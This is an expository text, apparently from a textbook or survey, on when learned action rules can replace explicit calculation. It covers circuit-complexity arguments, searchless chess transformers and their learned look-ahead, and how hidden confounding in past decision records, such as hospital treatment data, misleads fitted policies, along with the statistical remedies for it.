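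*Execution Architectures and Compilation* (Russell, 1989) describes the same trade-off more generally. An agent's knowledge can range from fully declarative, meaning explicit facts that it has to reason with, to fully compiled, meaning transformed into a faster form that produces approximately the same behaviour. Furcy (1999) summarises the version in Russell and Wefald's 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. At one end, the agent applies decision theory to explicit knowledge. At the other, it matches condition-action rules directly against its sensor readings. Complicated conditions take up space and are slow to match, so the agent can use rough rules as defaults and let more precise ones override them if there is time.

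In *Planning Using Multiple Execution Architectures*, Ogasawara and Russell (1993) tried this approach in examples with an autonomous underwater vehicle. The vehicle has a default plan ready and estimates whether further planning would be worth more than acting on the default immediately.

### A hard value function with an easy rule

Whether a compact function exists can depend on which function the designer wants. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) describes a problem in which the state is a string of $n$ bits. On each of $n$ steps, the agent picks two positions and flips the bits there, or picks the same position twice and changes nothing. It earns a reward of 1 for each step on which all the bits are zero.

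They measure complexity with circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, in which a gate can have any number of inputs. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. A function counts as simple if circuits of some fixed depth can compute it for every $n$ and the number of gates grows polynomially in $n$. Complexity theorists call the class of such functions $\mathsf{AC}^0$.

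The dynamics are simple in this sense because a bit's new value depends only on its old value and on whether the action specifies its position. The reward is also simple, since one AND gate can check that no bit is 1.

The optimal value function is not simple. Flipping two bits never changes whether the number of ones is even or odd, so the agent can reach all zeros only if it starts with an even number. With $k$ ones at the start, the highest total reward it can get is

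$$V^*(s) = \begin{cases} n - k/2 & \text{if } k \text{ is even} \\ 0 & \text{if } k \text{ is odd} \end{cases}$$

For example, from 101101 it needs two moves to clear the four ones, and then it collects the reward on the remaining four of its six steps. A circuit must compute the parity of the string even to tell whether the value is above zero. Furst and colleagues proved in 1984 that no circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute parity for every $n$.

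Zhu and colleagues suggest that such gaps help explain why systems that learn a model of the world usually need less data than systems that learn values. They also fitted networks to several simulated robot tasks, and the errors were consistently lower for the dynamics and the reward than for the optimal action values.

But an agent can act perfectly here without knowing any values. It can flip two of the 1s, for instance the first and the last, and leave the string alone when no 1s are left. A circuit of fixed depth can find the first 1, because it is the only 1 with nothing but 0s before it, and can find the last 1 in the same way. If the number of 1s is odd, the agent ends up with a single 1 that it can't remove, but no other rule earns anything from that start either, so the agent doesn't need to know whether the number is odd. The difficulty of computing the value function is therefore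 a reason against training a value predictor, but not against training a rule that outputs the action.

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that parity is hard only for very weak circuits. Circuits with added majority-vote gates can compute it, and an ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers can represent it.

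They give a stronger example of the same pattern. The agent sees a diagram of a logic circuit, works out one gate at a time and earns a reward if the final gate comes out true. A good rule only has to pick a gate whose inputs are already known. The value at the start depends on the output of the entire circuit, and computing it is P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that doing many steps in parallel can't greatly speed up such problems. A network with a fixed number of layers computes in this parallel way, so it probably can't represent the value function at a reasonable size.

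### When the best action itself is hard to compute

In another of Feng and Zhong's problems, the rule is also hard to compute. The agent sees a logical formula with $n$ yes-or-no variables, made up of clauses such as "A or B or not C". It first either gives up, for a guaranteed reward of 0.5, or continues. If it continues, it sets the variables one by one and receives 1 if every clause is then true and 0 otherwise.

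The dynamics and the reward are again in $\mathsf{AC}^0$, because each action sets one variable and checking the clauses is easy. But continuing is the best first action only if some setting of the variables makes every clause true. Deciding whether such a setting exists is the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Choosing the right first action is therefore also NP-complete.

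If P ≠ NP, as is conjectured but not proven, no polynomial-time algorithm can choose the best first action for every formula.

An agent that calculates also faces this difficulty. It can store the dynamics and the reward in very little space, but it has to search for a satisfying assignment for every new formula. A learned rule might seem to have an advantage, because amortisation moves the heavy computation into training. Perhaps a designer with unlimited time could prepare a small, fast rule for formulas of a given length.

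Jonsson and Backstrom encode 3-SAT as a planning problem and prove that no rule can be small, run in polynomial time and reach the goal in every solvable case unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on top of NP, collapses. This holds whatever information the rule contains and however long it took to prepare, as long as the amount is polynomial in the size of the problem. Most theorists think the hierarchy doesn't collapse, though this is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP and equally unproven.

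If either requirement goes, the task becomes easy. Someone with enough space can store the whole table as a decision tree and look up actions quickly. Someone with enough time can use a compact planner that plans afresh at every step and carries out only the first action. (It has to look for the shortest plan each time. Otherwise it may switch something off, plan again, switch it back on and continue like this forever.)

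These theorems are about the worst case, so a small rule that is wrong only about a few rare formulas can still have very little regret. The best rule for acting in a world can also be simpler than the world itself. If one action is best in every situation, the rule has a single entry, however complicated the dynamics are.

### Chess without search

Chess was one of Ginsberg's examples of a problem with no compact plan. Shifting one piece by a square can completely change the best move, so he saw no reason to think a reasonable number of gates could express the right response to every position. Chess engines traditionally avoid the problem by searching through many possible sequences of moves before choosing one.

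In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of that search a fixed network could replace. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest engine, spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. This produced about 15 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor 24 years. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. The largest has one parameter for every 57 estimates in its training data, so it can't simply store them. It also has to handle new positions, because only 1.33% of the starting positions in the test puzzles had appeared in training.

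The network played by predicting a value for each legal move and choosing the highest. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, in which every move of the solution had to be right, compared with 99.8% for its teacher. In fast "blitz" games on Lichess it reached a rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against other programs. (On this scale, a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about three quarters of the available points.)

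Ruoss and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference. On Lichess, people mostly play people and programs mostly play programs, so the two ratings may not be comparable. People also tend to resign when they are losing badly, and programs may punish occasional tactical errors more severely than people do.

The network's input is the current position with very little history, so it can't detect when a repeated position is about to make the game a draw. It also can't follow a plan from one move to the next. A forced win in three moves and one in five both count as a 100% chance of winning, so the network may switch between them and finish neither. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the network's top five moves all looked almost certain to win, so their player was not entirely free of search.

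They also ran a tournament between several programs. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, took part both with its normal search and with its network alone:

| Player | Search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, predicting move values | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, choosing the move its network ranks first | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, choosing by its network's predicted values | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
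| Leela, with 400 simulations per move | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, with 50 milliseconds for each legal move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Leela with search is rated 440 points higher than the better of the two Leela players without search. A network of this size has therefore learned much of what search finds, but by no means all.

### Predicting the move or its value

Ruoss and colleagues' best chess player predicts a value for every legal move, so it is not a pure evidence-to-action rule. They also trained a version to predict only the move Stockfish ranked best. In a comparison of smaller networks with 9 million parameters each, this version solved 65.7% of puzzles, against 83.3% for the one trained on move values, and its rating was 492 points lower.

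Part of the gap came from the amount of data. A position has about 30 legal moves, so the same games supply about 30 move values for every best move. When Ruoss and colleagues trained both networks on the same number of examples, the gap shrank to 252 points. They suggest that learning only from the best move may explain much of the rest. A best-move label doesn't distinguish a slightly inferior move from a blunder, which is the same loss of information as in the earlier example of actions A and B.

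Predicting moves can work much better than this. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) designed a transformer around the geometry of the chessboard and trained it on 500 million games that an earlier network had played against itself using search. When it played the move it ranked first, it was rated 2347. Ruoss and colleagues' best network was rated 2299 on the same scale and used 30 times as much computation per move. Choosing by predicted value raised the new network's rating to 2385, but took 20 times as much computation as choosing directly. Much of the large gap in the 2024 comparison therefore came from the training data and network design.

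More recent work has improved these players and also made clearer why copying a search engine is not ideal. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) identifies two mismatches. Networks like Leela's learn from how often the search visited each move, which is only a rough guide to the best move for a player without search. A sacrifice that wins after ten exact replies, for instance, is a good move only for someone who will find the replies. The network also meets different positions in its own games from those in the stronger player's games. The paper's remedy is to let the network play against itself without search and learn from the results. (It describes the best searchless networks as playing at master strength and avoids the word "grandmaster", which it thinks goes beyond the evidence.)

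Search remains useful even with a better rule. *Chessformer* (2026) trained a searchless network with 191 million parameters and then put it into the full Leela engine. Versions of Leela that combined the new architecture with search finished ahead of Stockfish in several elite tournaments. The top engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives their April 2026 ratings as 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on an engine scale that isn't comparable with the Lichess ratings.

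### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that maps a position to a move in one pass may still do something like search within that pass. It has a fixed number of layers, and each can build on the results of the last. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks with the same number of parameters but different depths. Those with eight or more layers solved about 80% of the puzzles, while those with two and four layers solved 55% and 41%. Going from 16 to 32 layers brought no improvement.

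More direct evidence comes from changing a network's internal activity and observing the effect on its choice of move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how Jenner and colleagues did this in 2024 with Leela's policy network, the part that ranks moves, using puzzles that are hard to solve without considering future moves. Changing the activity at squares where later moves of the solution would land had an unusually large effect on the network's first move. The researchers also found components that passed information from the third move's square back to the first's.

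Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this work and found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The network also processes several lines of play, though how far ahead it looks varies greatly with the position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a later Leela network with 15 layers. Playing without search, that network won all five of its games against a human rated above 2100.

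So a learned rule can contain some of the calculation it replaces, even though nobody programmed it to. Some researchers now train for this deliberately. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) trains a network to look ahead when choosing a move, so it needs neither a hand-written search algorithm nor a separate value network.

Learned look-ahead is less dependable than a search algorithm, however, because other parts of the network can override it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examined whether look-ahead had failed in "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network finds the correct solution and then loses it. It reports that learned expectations about which moves are good can override look-ahead. Finding look-ahead in a network is therefore not enough to predict that it will determine the network's moves.

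## Confounding in records of past decisions

The chess networks learned from an engine that had scored every legal move. Hospital records are a poorer source of training data, because doctors often act on things they don't write down, such as a patient's frailty. A rule can therefore fit such records perfectly and still recommend the wrong action.

### A helpful treatment that looks harmful

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severe cases and half are mild, but nobody records which is which. The doctors can tell, and they treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Treatment raises the chance of recovery from 0.2 to 0.4 in severe cases and from 0.8 to 0.9 in mild ones, so it helps both groups. Out of 100 typical patients:

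| Patients | Number | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 45 | 18 |
| Mild, treated | 5 | 4.5 |
| Severe, untreated | 5 | 1 |
| Mild, untreated | 45 | 36 |

If the doctors treated everyone, 65 of the 100 patients would recover, and if they treated no one, 50 would, so treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.15. But without the severity column, the records show 22.5 recoveries among 50 treated patients, a rate of 0.45, and 37 among 50 untreated patients, or 0.74, so treatment seems to lower the chance of recovery by 0.29.

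A rule fitted to these records withholds the treatment from everybody. Its designer expects 74% of patients to recover, but only 50% do. That is worse than the doctors' own practice, under which 59.5% recover, and much worse than treating everyone.

Collecting more records makes the designer almost certain of the wrong answer. The apparent harm is about 3 times its standard error with 100 records and about 31 times with 10,000.

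The comparison fails because the rule changes who gets treated. The figure of 0.45 applies to a group in which 90% of patients are severe cases. When a rule without access to severity selects the patients, the treated group no longer has that proportion of severe cases. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the same mismatch between old data shaped by a hidden variable and a new policy that uses only the observed context.

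### An explicit calculation can make the same mistake

An agent that keeps beliefs and values separate can make the same error. Suppose recovery has a utility of 1 and any other outcome has 0. If the agent takes its probabilities from the records, it calculates an expected utility of 0.45 for treatment and 0.74 for no treatment, so it withholds the treatment, as the learned rule does.

The mistake is in the choice of probability. Write $y$ for recovery and $z$ for severity. The frequency in the records is

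$$P(y \mid a) = \sum_z P(z \mid a)\,P(y \mid a, z)$$

but the decision depends on

$$P(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(y \mid a, z)$$

The two differ only in how they weight severe and mild cases. The first uses the proportions among patients who received action $a$, which gives 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45 for treatment. The second uses the proportions among all patients, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65.

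No analysis of the records alone can show that the two differ. Imagine a second hospital where all patients are alike, the doctors decide by tossing a coin, and the treatment cuts recovery from 0.74 to 0.45. Its records would look exactly like the first hospital's. Withholding the treatment is right in the second hospital but wrong in the first, so any method that uses only the records must give the wrong decision in at least one of them, whether or not it calculates expected values.

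With an assumption about how the doctors chose, an agent that calculates expected values can work out $P(y \mid do(a))$, and the designer of a learned rule can correct the training data. The agent and the rule then both give the treatment.

### Asthma and pneumonia

A well-known case is a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate method. On one data set, when comparing a patient who died with one who survived, they rated the first as higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

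Another system in the project learned rules that people could read, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send these patients home would have taken away the care that lowered their risk.

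This case differs slightly from the worked example because asthma was in the records, but the model left out the care that followed from it. The model predicted the risk of death under the usual care, while the hospital needed to know the risk without admission. Even an analyst who knew what care each patient had received would have found few asthmatic patients at home to compare with those in intensive care, so overlap would have been poor.

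Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls a model of this kind good for health insurers but in need of repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients who get the usual care, and among those patients asthma does go with a lower risk.

The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in the neural networks, such as retraining them without asthmatic patients. But they kept the networks out of clinical trials because they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home too. The project used logistic regression instead. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but anyone could see the weight responsible and change it.

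Caruana and colleagues then fitted a newer type of readable model to 14,199 patients from the project. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods they tried, and it learned the asthma pattern again. It also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too get earlier and more aggressive care. A readable model helps only when the reader finds the error implausible. Most doctors would question whether asthma protects people from pneumonia, but they might well believe a model that showed that an unfamiliar drug lowers the chance of recovery.

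### Recording the confounder or randomising

If the doctors in the worked example had recorded severity, an analyst could have corrected for it. With other recorded evidence $x$, the calculation is

$$P(y \mid do(a), x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid a, x, z)$$

which statisticians call the adjustment formula. It requires ignorability given $x$ and $z$ together, so the doctors must not have acted on anything else that affects recovery. It also requires overlap.

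Overlap can be present but thin. In the hospital's 1,000 records, only 50 of the 500 mild cases were treated, and the formula uses those 50 to represent all 500.

Inverse propensity weighting, described earlier, depends on the same assumption. An analyst who doesn't know about severity sees that doctors treated half of the patients, counts each treated patient twice, and again estimates a recovery rate of 0.45 for treating everyone. With the true treatment probabilities, 0.9 for severe cases and 0.1 for mild ones, the 18 severe recoveries count as 18/0.9 = 20 and the 4.5 mild ones as 4.5/0.1 = 45. This gives the correct total of 65 recoveries out of 100 patients.

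The records can't show whether ignorability holds. Even with severity included, the doctors may also have considered something else, such as whether the patient had family at home.

Randomising avoids this problem. If the hospital decides treatment by coin toss, about half of the treated patients and about half of the untreated ones are severe cases. The recovery rates are then near 0.65 and 0.50, even if nobody has considered severity as a factor.

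In a randomised trial with 1,000 patients, though, about 575 would recover, 20 fewer than under the doctors' usual practice. If the hospital then treated everyone, it would gain 55 recoveries per 1,000 patients, so it would make up for the 20 lost recoveries after another 364 patients. But the hospital can't know this beforehand, and Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to get better data.

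### When the rule can't use the confounder

Sometimes the confounder is in the old records, but the rule can't use it for new decisions. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) gives the example of a child abuse hotline, where the call worker decides whether to investigate based partly on what the caller says. The hotline records the call, but its software can't analyse speech quickly enough to help with the decision. In other cases the law forbids using a variable such as race, or an institution wants a rule simple enough for people to follow.

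A common response is to delete the variable before training, which turns a known confounder into a hidden one. In the worked example, deleting severity would bring back the estimates of 0.45 and 0.74. Guessing the missing variable from the other evidence at decision time doesn't help either, because the guess adds no information to that evidence.

Coston and colleagues instead use the variable in training and then average it out. To estimate recovery under treatment, they first fit a model to the treated patients using all the recorded variables, including severity. They use this model to make a prediction for every patient, treated or not, and then fit a second model that estimates those predictions from the permitted variables alone. In the example, the first model predicts 0.4 for severe cases and 0.9 for mild ones. There are no other variables, so the second model predicts the average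 over all patients, which is 0.65.

Any errors in the first model carry over to the second, so their preferred version adds a correction. It replaces the first model's prediction $\hat\mu$ for each patient with

$$\hat\mu + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\text{treated}\}}{\hat\pi}\,(y - \hat\mu)$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the estimated probability that the doctors would treat that patient. Suppose the first model is badly wrong and predicts 0.45 for everybody. The 45 treated severe cases recover at a rate 0.05 below the prediction, which contributes 45 × (−0.05)/0.9 = −2.5. The 5 treated mild cases recover at a rate 0.45 above it, which contributes 5 × 0.45/0.1 = 22.5. Spread over 100 patients, the correction is +0.20, and it brings the estimate back to 0.65.

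Statisticians call this method *doubly robust*. Its error depends on the product of the errors in the two estimates, so it works well if either the outcomes or the doctors' probabilities are easy to estimate. Like the adjustment formula, it works only if the training records include all the important confounders.

### Preparing for the worst confounding

When nobody recorded the confounder and a trial isn't possible, a designer can assume a limit on its influence. The usual form is the *marginal sensitivity model*, which Tan introduced in 2006. Let $e(x)$ be the share of patients with evidence $x$ whom the doctors treated, and $e(x,z)$ the share among those who also have the hidden characteristic $z$. The model assumes that

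$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{e(x,z)/(1-e(x,z))}{e(x)/(1-e(x))} \le \Lambda$$

so knowing $z$ changes the odds of treatment by a factor of at most $\Lambda$. If $\Lambda$ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the worked example the overall odds of treatment are 1 to 1, but they are 9 to 1 for severe cases and 1 to 9 for mild ones, so $\Lambda$ has to be at least 9.

This limits how unrepresentative the treated patients can be. With $\Lambda = 9$, each treated patient had between a 10% and a 90% chance of treatment, and so represents between 1.11 and 10 patients. The 50 treated patients have to represent all 100. In the worst case, the 22.5 who recovered represent only 1.11 patients each, and treating everyone would give a recovery rate of 0.25. In the best case, 5 of those who recovered represent 10 patients each, and the rate would be 0.69. The same reasoning gives a recovery rate between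 0.41 and 0.86 for treating no one. The effect of treatment is therefore between −0.61 and +0.28.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting an evaluation with a wide range until more data resolve the confounding. One can also vary $\Lambda$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes sensitivity analysis as reporting how quickly a recommendation changes as hidden bias grows. In the example, the whole range stays below zero until $\Lambda$ reaches about 2.1. Someone sure that every patient had between a 32% and a 68% chance of treatment could correctly conclude from these records that treating everyone would be worse than treating no one, but the real doctors were much more selective than that assumption allows.

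A range of effects doesn't determine a decision on its own, so the choice of criterion matters a great deal. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) work out several criteria in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*. One is to choose the rule with the best worst-case outcome. Here that means withholding the treatment, because a worst case of 0.41 is better than one of 0.25, and this is the same mistake that came from ignoring confounding. Another is to start from an existing rule and change it only where the whole range of effects lies on one side of zero. At $\Lambda = 9$ the range includes zero, so the existing rule stays the same.

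They also consider letting people continue to choose for themselves whether to take part in a programme. For the hospital, this would mean leaving the decision to the doctors. Their recovery rate of 0.595 can be read from the records without any assumption about confounding, and it is higher than the worst case for treating everyone or no one. Leaving the decision to them is sensible when they can see something that a rule fitted to their records cannot use. However, their recovery rate is still 0.055 lower than treating everyone would achieve.

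Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning Under Unobserved Confounding*, describe maximising the worst-case outcome and maximising the worst-case improvement over an existing rule as equivalent goals. But in the worked example, the two goals lead to different choices if the hospital already treats everyone. Withholding the treatment has the better worst-case outcome, but it might lower the recovery rate by 0.28, so maximising the worst-case improvement means continuing to treat everyone.

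Their experiments do show clearly when worst-case methods pay off. They simulated data with different amounts of hidden confounding and measured how much each learned rule improved on choosing at random. (The figures are on the simulation's own outcome scale, and the robust method had the correct $\Lambda$.)

| True $\Lambda$ | Standard doubly robust method | Robust method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.12 |
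| 4 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

With weak confounding, the robust method was slightly worse because it guarded against confounding that was barely present. With strong confounding it was far better, although it too lost most of its advantage over random choice. When the true $\Lambda$ was 7, the robust method still beat the standard one with its assumed $\Lambda$ set as high as 100. Hess and colleagues also took data from a randomised trial of stroke treatments, introduced confounding by removing certain patients according to their blood pressure, and then deleted the blood pressure readings. The robust method learned the best rule there as well, with $\Lambda$ set to 24.

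### Choosing the bound

Nobody knows the true $\Lambda$, and the recommendation can depend heavily on it. Jin and colleagues applied their methods to 9,223 applicants to an American job training programme. An experiment had randomly assigned eligibility, but about 23% of people didn't follow their assignment, so those who took part may have been more motivated. The rule learned by assuming no hidden confounding assigned nearly everyone to training. The rule with the best worst-case gain over no training assigned almost nobody to it once $\Lambda$ reached 1.5. The rule with the best worst-case earnings still assigned training at $\Lambda = 2$ to people with at least 10.5 years of education and previous earnings below $35,144.

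Their other application was Head Start, an American preschool programme for children from low-income families. To choose $\Lambda$, they left out each recorded characteristic in turn and measured how much the estimated odds of enrolment changed. Family income had the largest effect, a factor of 3.6, so they assumed no hidden characteristic had a larger one. A rule that ignored confounding sent no children to Head Start, while the robust rule sent a disadvantaged group there. Jin and colleagues welcome this as closer to the programme's mission. But the result isn't evidence that these children would learn more, since nobody knows what the best rule would have been.

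Knowledge about past decision-makers can narrow the range. In *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders*, Edmonds, Ye and colleagues (2026) study scores used to decide who gets scarce help, such as housing for people at risk of homelessness. A caseworker may learn of domestic violence in conversation and find the person a home without recording the reason. People in that situation then seldom appear in the records of those who got no help, so a score fitted to those records underestimates how badly they would have done without help. The score therefore gives low priority to the people caseworkers had put first.

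Edmonds and colleagues also assume that decision-makers on average used what they knew to help those in greater need. For the hospital, this means that the untreated patients were healthier than average, so the recovery rate if no one were treated is at most 0.74. This raises the lower bound on the effect of treatment from −0.61 to −0.49 and leaves the upper bound at +0.28. Treatment could still be harmful or beneficial, so the assumption doesn't settle the decision.

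They tested their method on 15 data sets with artificial confounding. It cut calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual risks, by up to 28.9% compared with a standard doubly robust method. Its rankings improved much less, since a good bound can prevent overconfidence but can't replace the missing information. At the strongest confounding, the correlation between its ranking of people and the ideal one was about 0.51, compared with 0.49 for inverse propensity weighting and 0.88 for a method given all the outcomes.

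Bounds become even less informative when a confounder affects a series of decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports applications to sepsis care and to a trial for autistic children. The comparison between policies remained conclusive with a bound above 5 on the confounder's influence when only one decision was confounded, but was uninformative at about 1.5 when every decision was. The influences can compound across decisions. For example, a factor of 1.5 at each of five decisions multiplies to 7.6.

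### When confounding leaves the decision right

Now suppose the doctors instead treat 90% of mild cases and 10% of severe ones, perhaps because they think severe cases are hopeless. Of the 50 treated patients, 42.5 recover, and of the 50 untreated ones, 13 do. The apparent effect is 0.85 − 0.26 = 0.59, about four times the true effect. But a rule fitted to these records still treats everyone, which is the best decision.

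The earlier estimate of +5 for a true effect of +1 did no harm for the same reason. The table shows how the result depends on the doctors' habits when they treat half of all patients.

| Severe cases treated | Mild cases treated | Apparent effect | Fitted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | −0.29 | withhold (wrong) |
| 60% | 40% | +0.04 | treat |
| 50% | 50% | +0.15 | treat |
| 10% | 90% | +0.59 | treat |

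The fitted rule goes wrong only if the doctors treat more than about 64% of severe cases. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2025), in *Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning*, turn this observation into a general condition. Let $h$ be the true effect for some kind of person, $\tau$ the threshold above which treatment is worthwhile, and $E[\hat h]$ the average estimate from confounded records. They define the *boundary bias* as

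$$\frac{h - E[\hat h]}{h - \tau}$$

This ratio measures how far confounding pushes the estimate towards the threshold, as a fraction of the distance between the true effect and the threshold. When the ratio is above 1, the average estimate is on the wrong side of the threshold. With a threshold of zero, the ratio is (0.15 + 0.29)/0.15 = 2.9 when the doctors favour severe cases and −2.9 when they favour mild ones.

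They compare a confounded estimate with an unbiased one from an experiment, which is usually much smaller and therefore noisier. If both estimates follow a normal distribution, the confounded one leads to fewer wrong decisions when

$$\text{boundary bias} < 1 - \sqrt{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the variance of the confounded estimate divided by that of the experimental one. If the boundary bias is negative, the confounded records are better whenever they are at least as precise, because their bias pushes the estimate further onto the correct side. If it is above 1, no number of records can help.

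When the boundary bias is between 0 and 1, whether the records or the trial are the better guide depends on the amount of data. If the doctors treat 60% of severe and 40% of mild cases, the bias is 0.73, so $\gamma$ has to be below 0.07 for the records to be better. The hospital would need about 14 times as many ordinary records as trial patients.

Whether overestimating an effect is harmless also depends on the threshold. Suppose the treatment is so expensive that it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of recovery by at least 0.30. The true effect of 0.15 is too small, but the records of the doctors who favour mild cases still show an apparent effect of 0.59, so the fitted rule wrongly treats everyone. A hospital can't tell from the estimate alone whether the overestimate is harmless.

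### When confounding preserves a ranking

A firm that can afford to send an offer to only 10% of its customers needs to know which customers the offer would affect most, but not how large each effect would be. Confounding that inflates every estimate by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged.

Fernández-Loría and Provost give weaker conditions than ignorability under which the confounded ranking is correct. They combine everything that makes a person likely to get the treatment into a hidden quantity $U$, and the person gets it when $U$ is above zero. The recorded evidence shifts the average of $U$, and the remaining variation has a symmetric, bell-like distribution. The outcome without treatment and the effect of treatment are both linear in $U$. Finally, evidence associated with a higher $U$ must not also change the effect in the opposite direction through some other route.

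Given these assumptions, the ranking is right if the following product is positive for everyone:

$$\alpha_{\text{effect}} \times \alpha_{\text{baseline}} \times \left(P(\text{treated} \mid x) - 0.5\right) > 0$$

Here $\alpha_{\text{effect}}$ is positive if people with a higher $U$ benefit more from treatment, and $\alpha_{\text{baseline}}$ is positive if they have better outcomes than others when untreated. An advertiser could meet the condition by showing adverts to most people, and especially to keen buyers, if keen buyers also respond most to adverts. The figure 0.5 appears because the gap in $U$ between treated and untreated people is smallest when half of them are treated. Above that level, groups with a larger share of treated people also have more bias, which exaggerates the differences between groups without changing their order.

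The doctors who favour severe cases treat patients who benefit more from treatment but would do worse without it. Their records would therefore meet the condition only if the doctors treated fewer than half of the patients in each group with the same recorded characteristics.

Nobody can confirm these assumptions from confounded records, but Fernández-Loría and Provost suggest four checks that might expose a clear failure:

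1. Estimate each person's probability of treatment, and see whether the probabilities are all above 0.5 or all below it.
2. See whether people with higher probabilities have larger estimated effects, and whether they have better predicted outcomes without treatment. Use the answers as guesses for the signs of the two $\alpha$s.
3. Put these signs into the inequality.
4. Look for recorded characteristics that relate to treatment and to the estimated effect in contradictory ways.

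The second check is the weakest because it infers the direction of hidden confounding from the direction of recorded confounding. They acknowledge that passing all four checks doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

### A test on 7,700 data sets

Fernández-Loría and Provost tested how often confounded records lead to good decisions, using data from a 2016 causal inference competition. The data cover 77 scenarios, each with 100 simulated data sets based on real information about 4,802 people. Because the outcomes are simulated, the effect of treatment on every person is known. They added hidden confounding by raising or lowering the outcomes of all treated people, so that the average estimated effect was wrong by between −100% and +100%. They trained one model on 4,000 confounded records and another on up to 4,000 randomised records, and under each model treated everyone with a positive estimated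 effect.

The next table compares the models when both had 4,000 records.

| Bias in the average effect | Data sets where the confounded model did at least as well |
|---|---|
| −100% | 1.2% |
| −50% | 10.9% |
| none | 47.3% |
| +50% | 21.7% |
| +100% | 20.3% |

Even an overestimate of 100% did much less damage than an underestimate of 50%, as the theory predicts when treatment helps most people. But with equal amounts of data, randomised records were better in most data sets whenever there was any bias. The main reason to use confounded records is therefore that they are cheaper and more plentiful.

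An experiment also causes a loss, because it assigns treatments at random to people who could have had the confounded model's choice. Fernández-Loría and Provost calculated how many later decisions it takes to make up this loss, leaving out data sets in which one model was better regardless. With a bias of 50% in either direction, the median was about 30 later decisions for each person in the experiment. A firm that experimented on 4,000 customers would need about 120,000 later decisions to make up the loss. Even with a bias of −100%, more than a quarter of the data sets required over 16,000 later decisions.

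The simulated confounding was fairly mild, however. Adding the same amount to every treated person's outcome shifts all the estimated effects equally, without changing their ranking. In real records the bias probably varies between people. The average estimated effect also never changed sign, because the largest underestimate only reduced it to zero. In the hospital where doctors favour severe cases, the bias is −293%, far outside the tested range.

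### Choosing whom to show an advert

Their advertising study used a randomised experiment by the advertising company Criteo with nearly 14 million users. Criteo targeted about 85% of the users with adverts. The adverts raised the share who visited the advertised website by 1.03 percentage points on average.

Fernández-Loría and Provost set aside half of the data for evaluation and introduced confounding into the other half. They removed the 10% of targeted users with the lowest values of the feature that best predicted visits, and the 10% of untargeted users with the highest values. Then they deleted the feature. This imitates the records of a company that advertises to people who were likely to visit anyway. In the remaining 6.3 million records, the adverts seemed to raise visits by 4.08 points, almost four times the true figure.

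A model trained on these records overestimated the average effect, but by less than 4.08 because other features partly made up for the missing one. A model trained on 50,000 randomised users estimated the average more accurately. But the confounded model, which had learned from over 100 times as many people, was generally better at choosing whom to target, except when the firm targeted only a small fraction of users. The learning curve suggested that a larger experiment wouldn't improve decisions enough to recover its cost, and the full data confirmed this.

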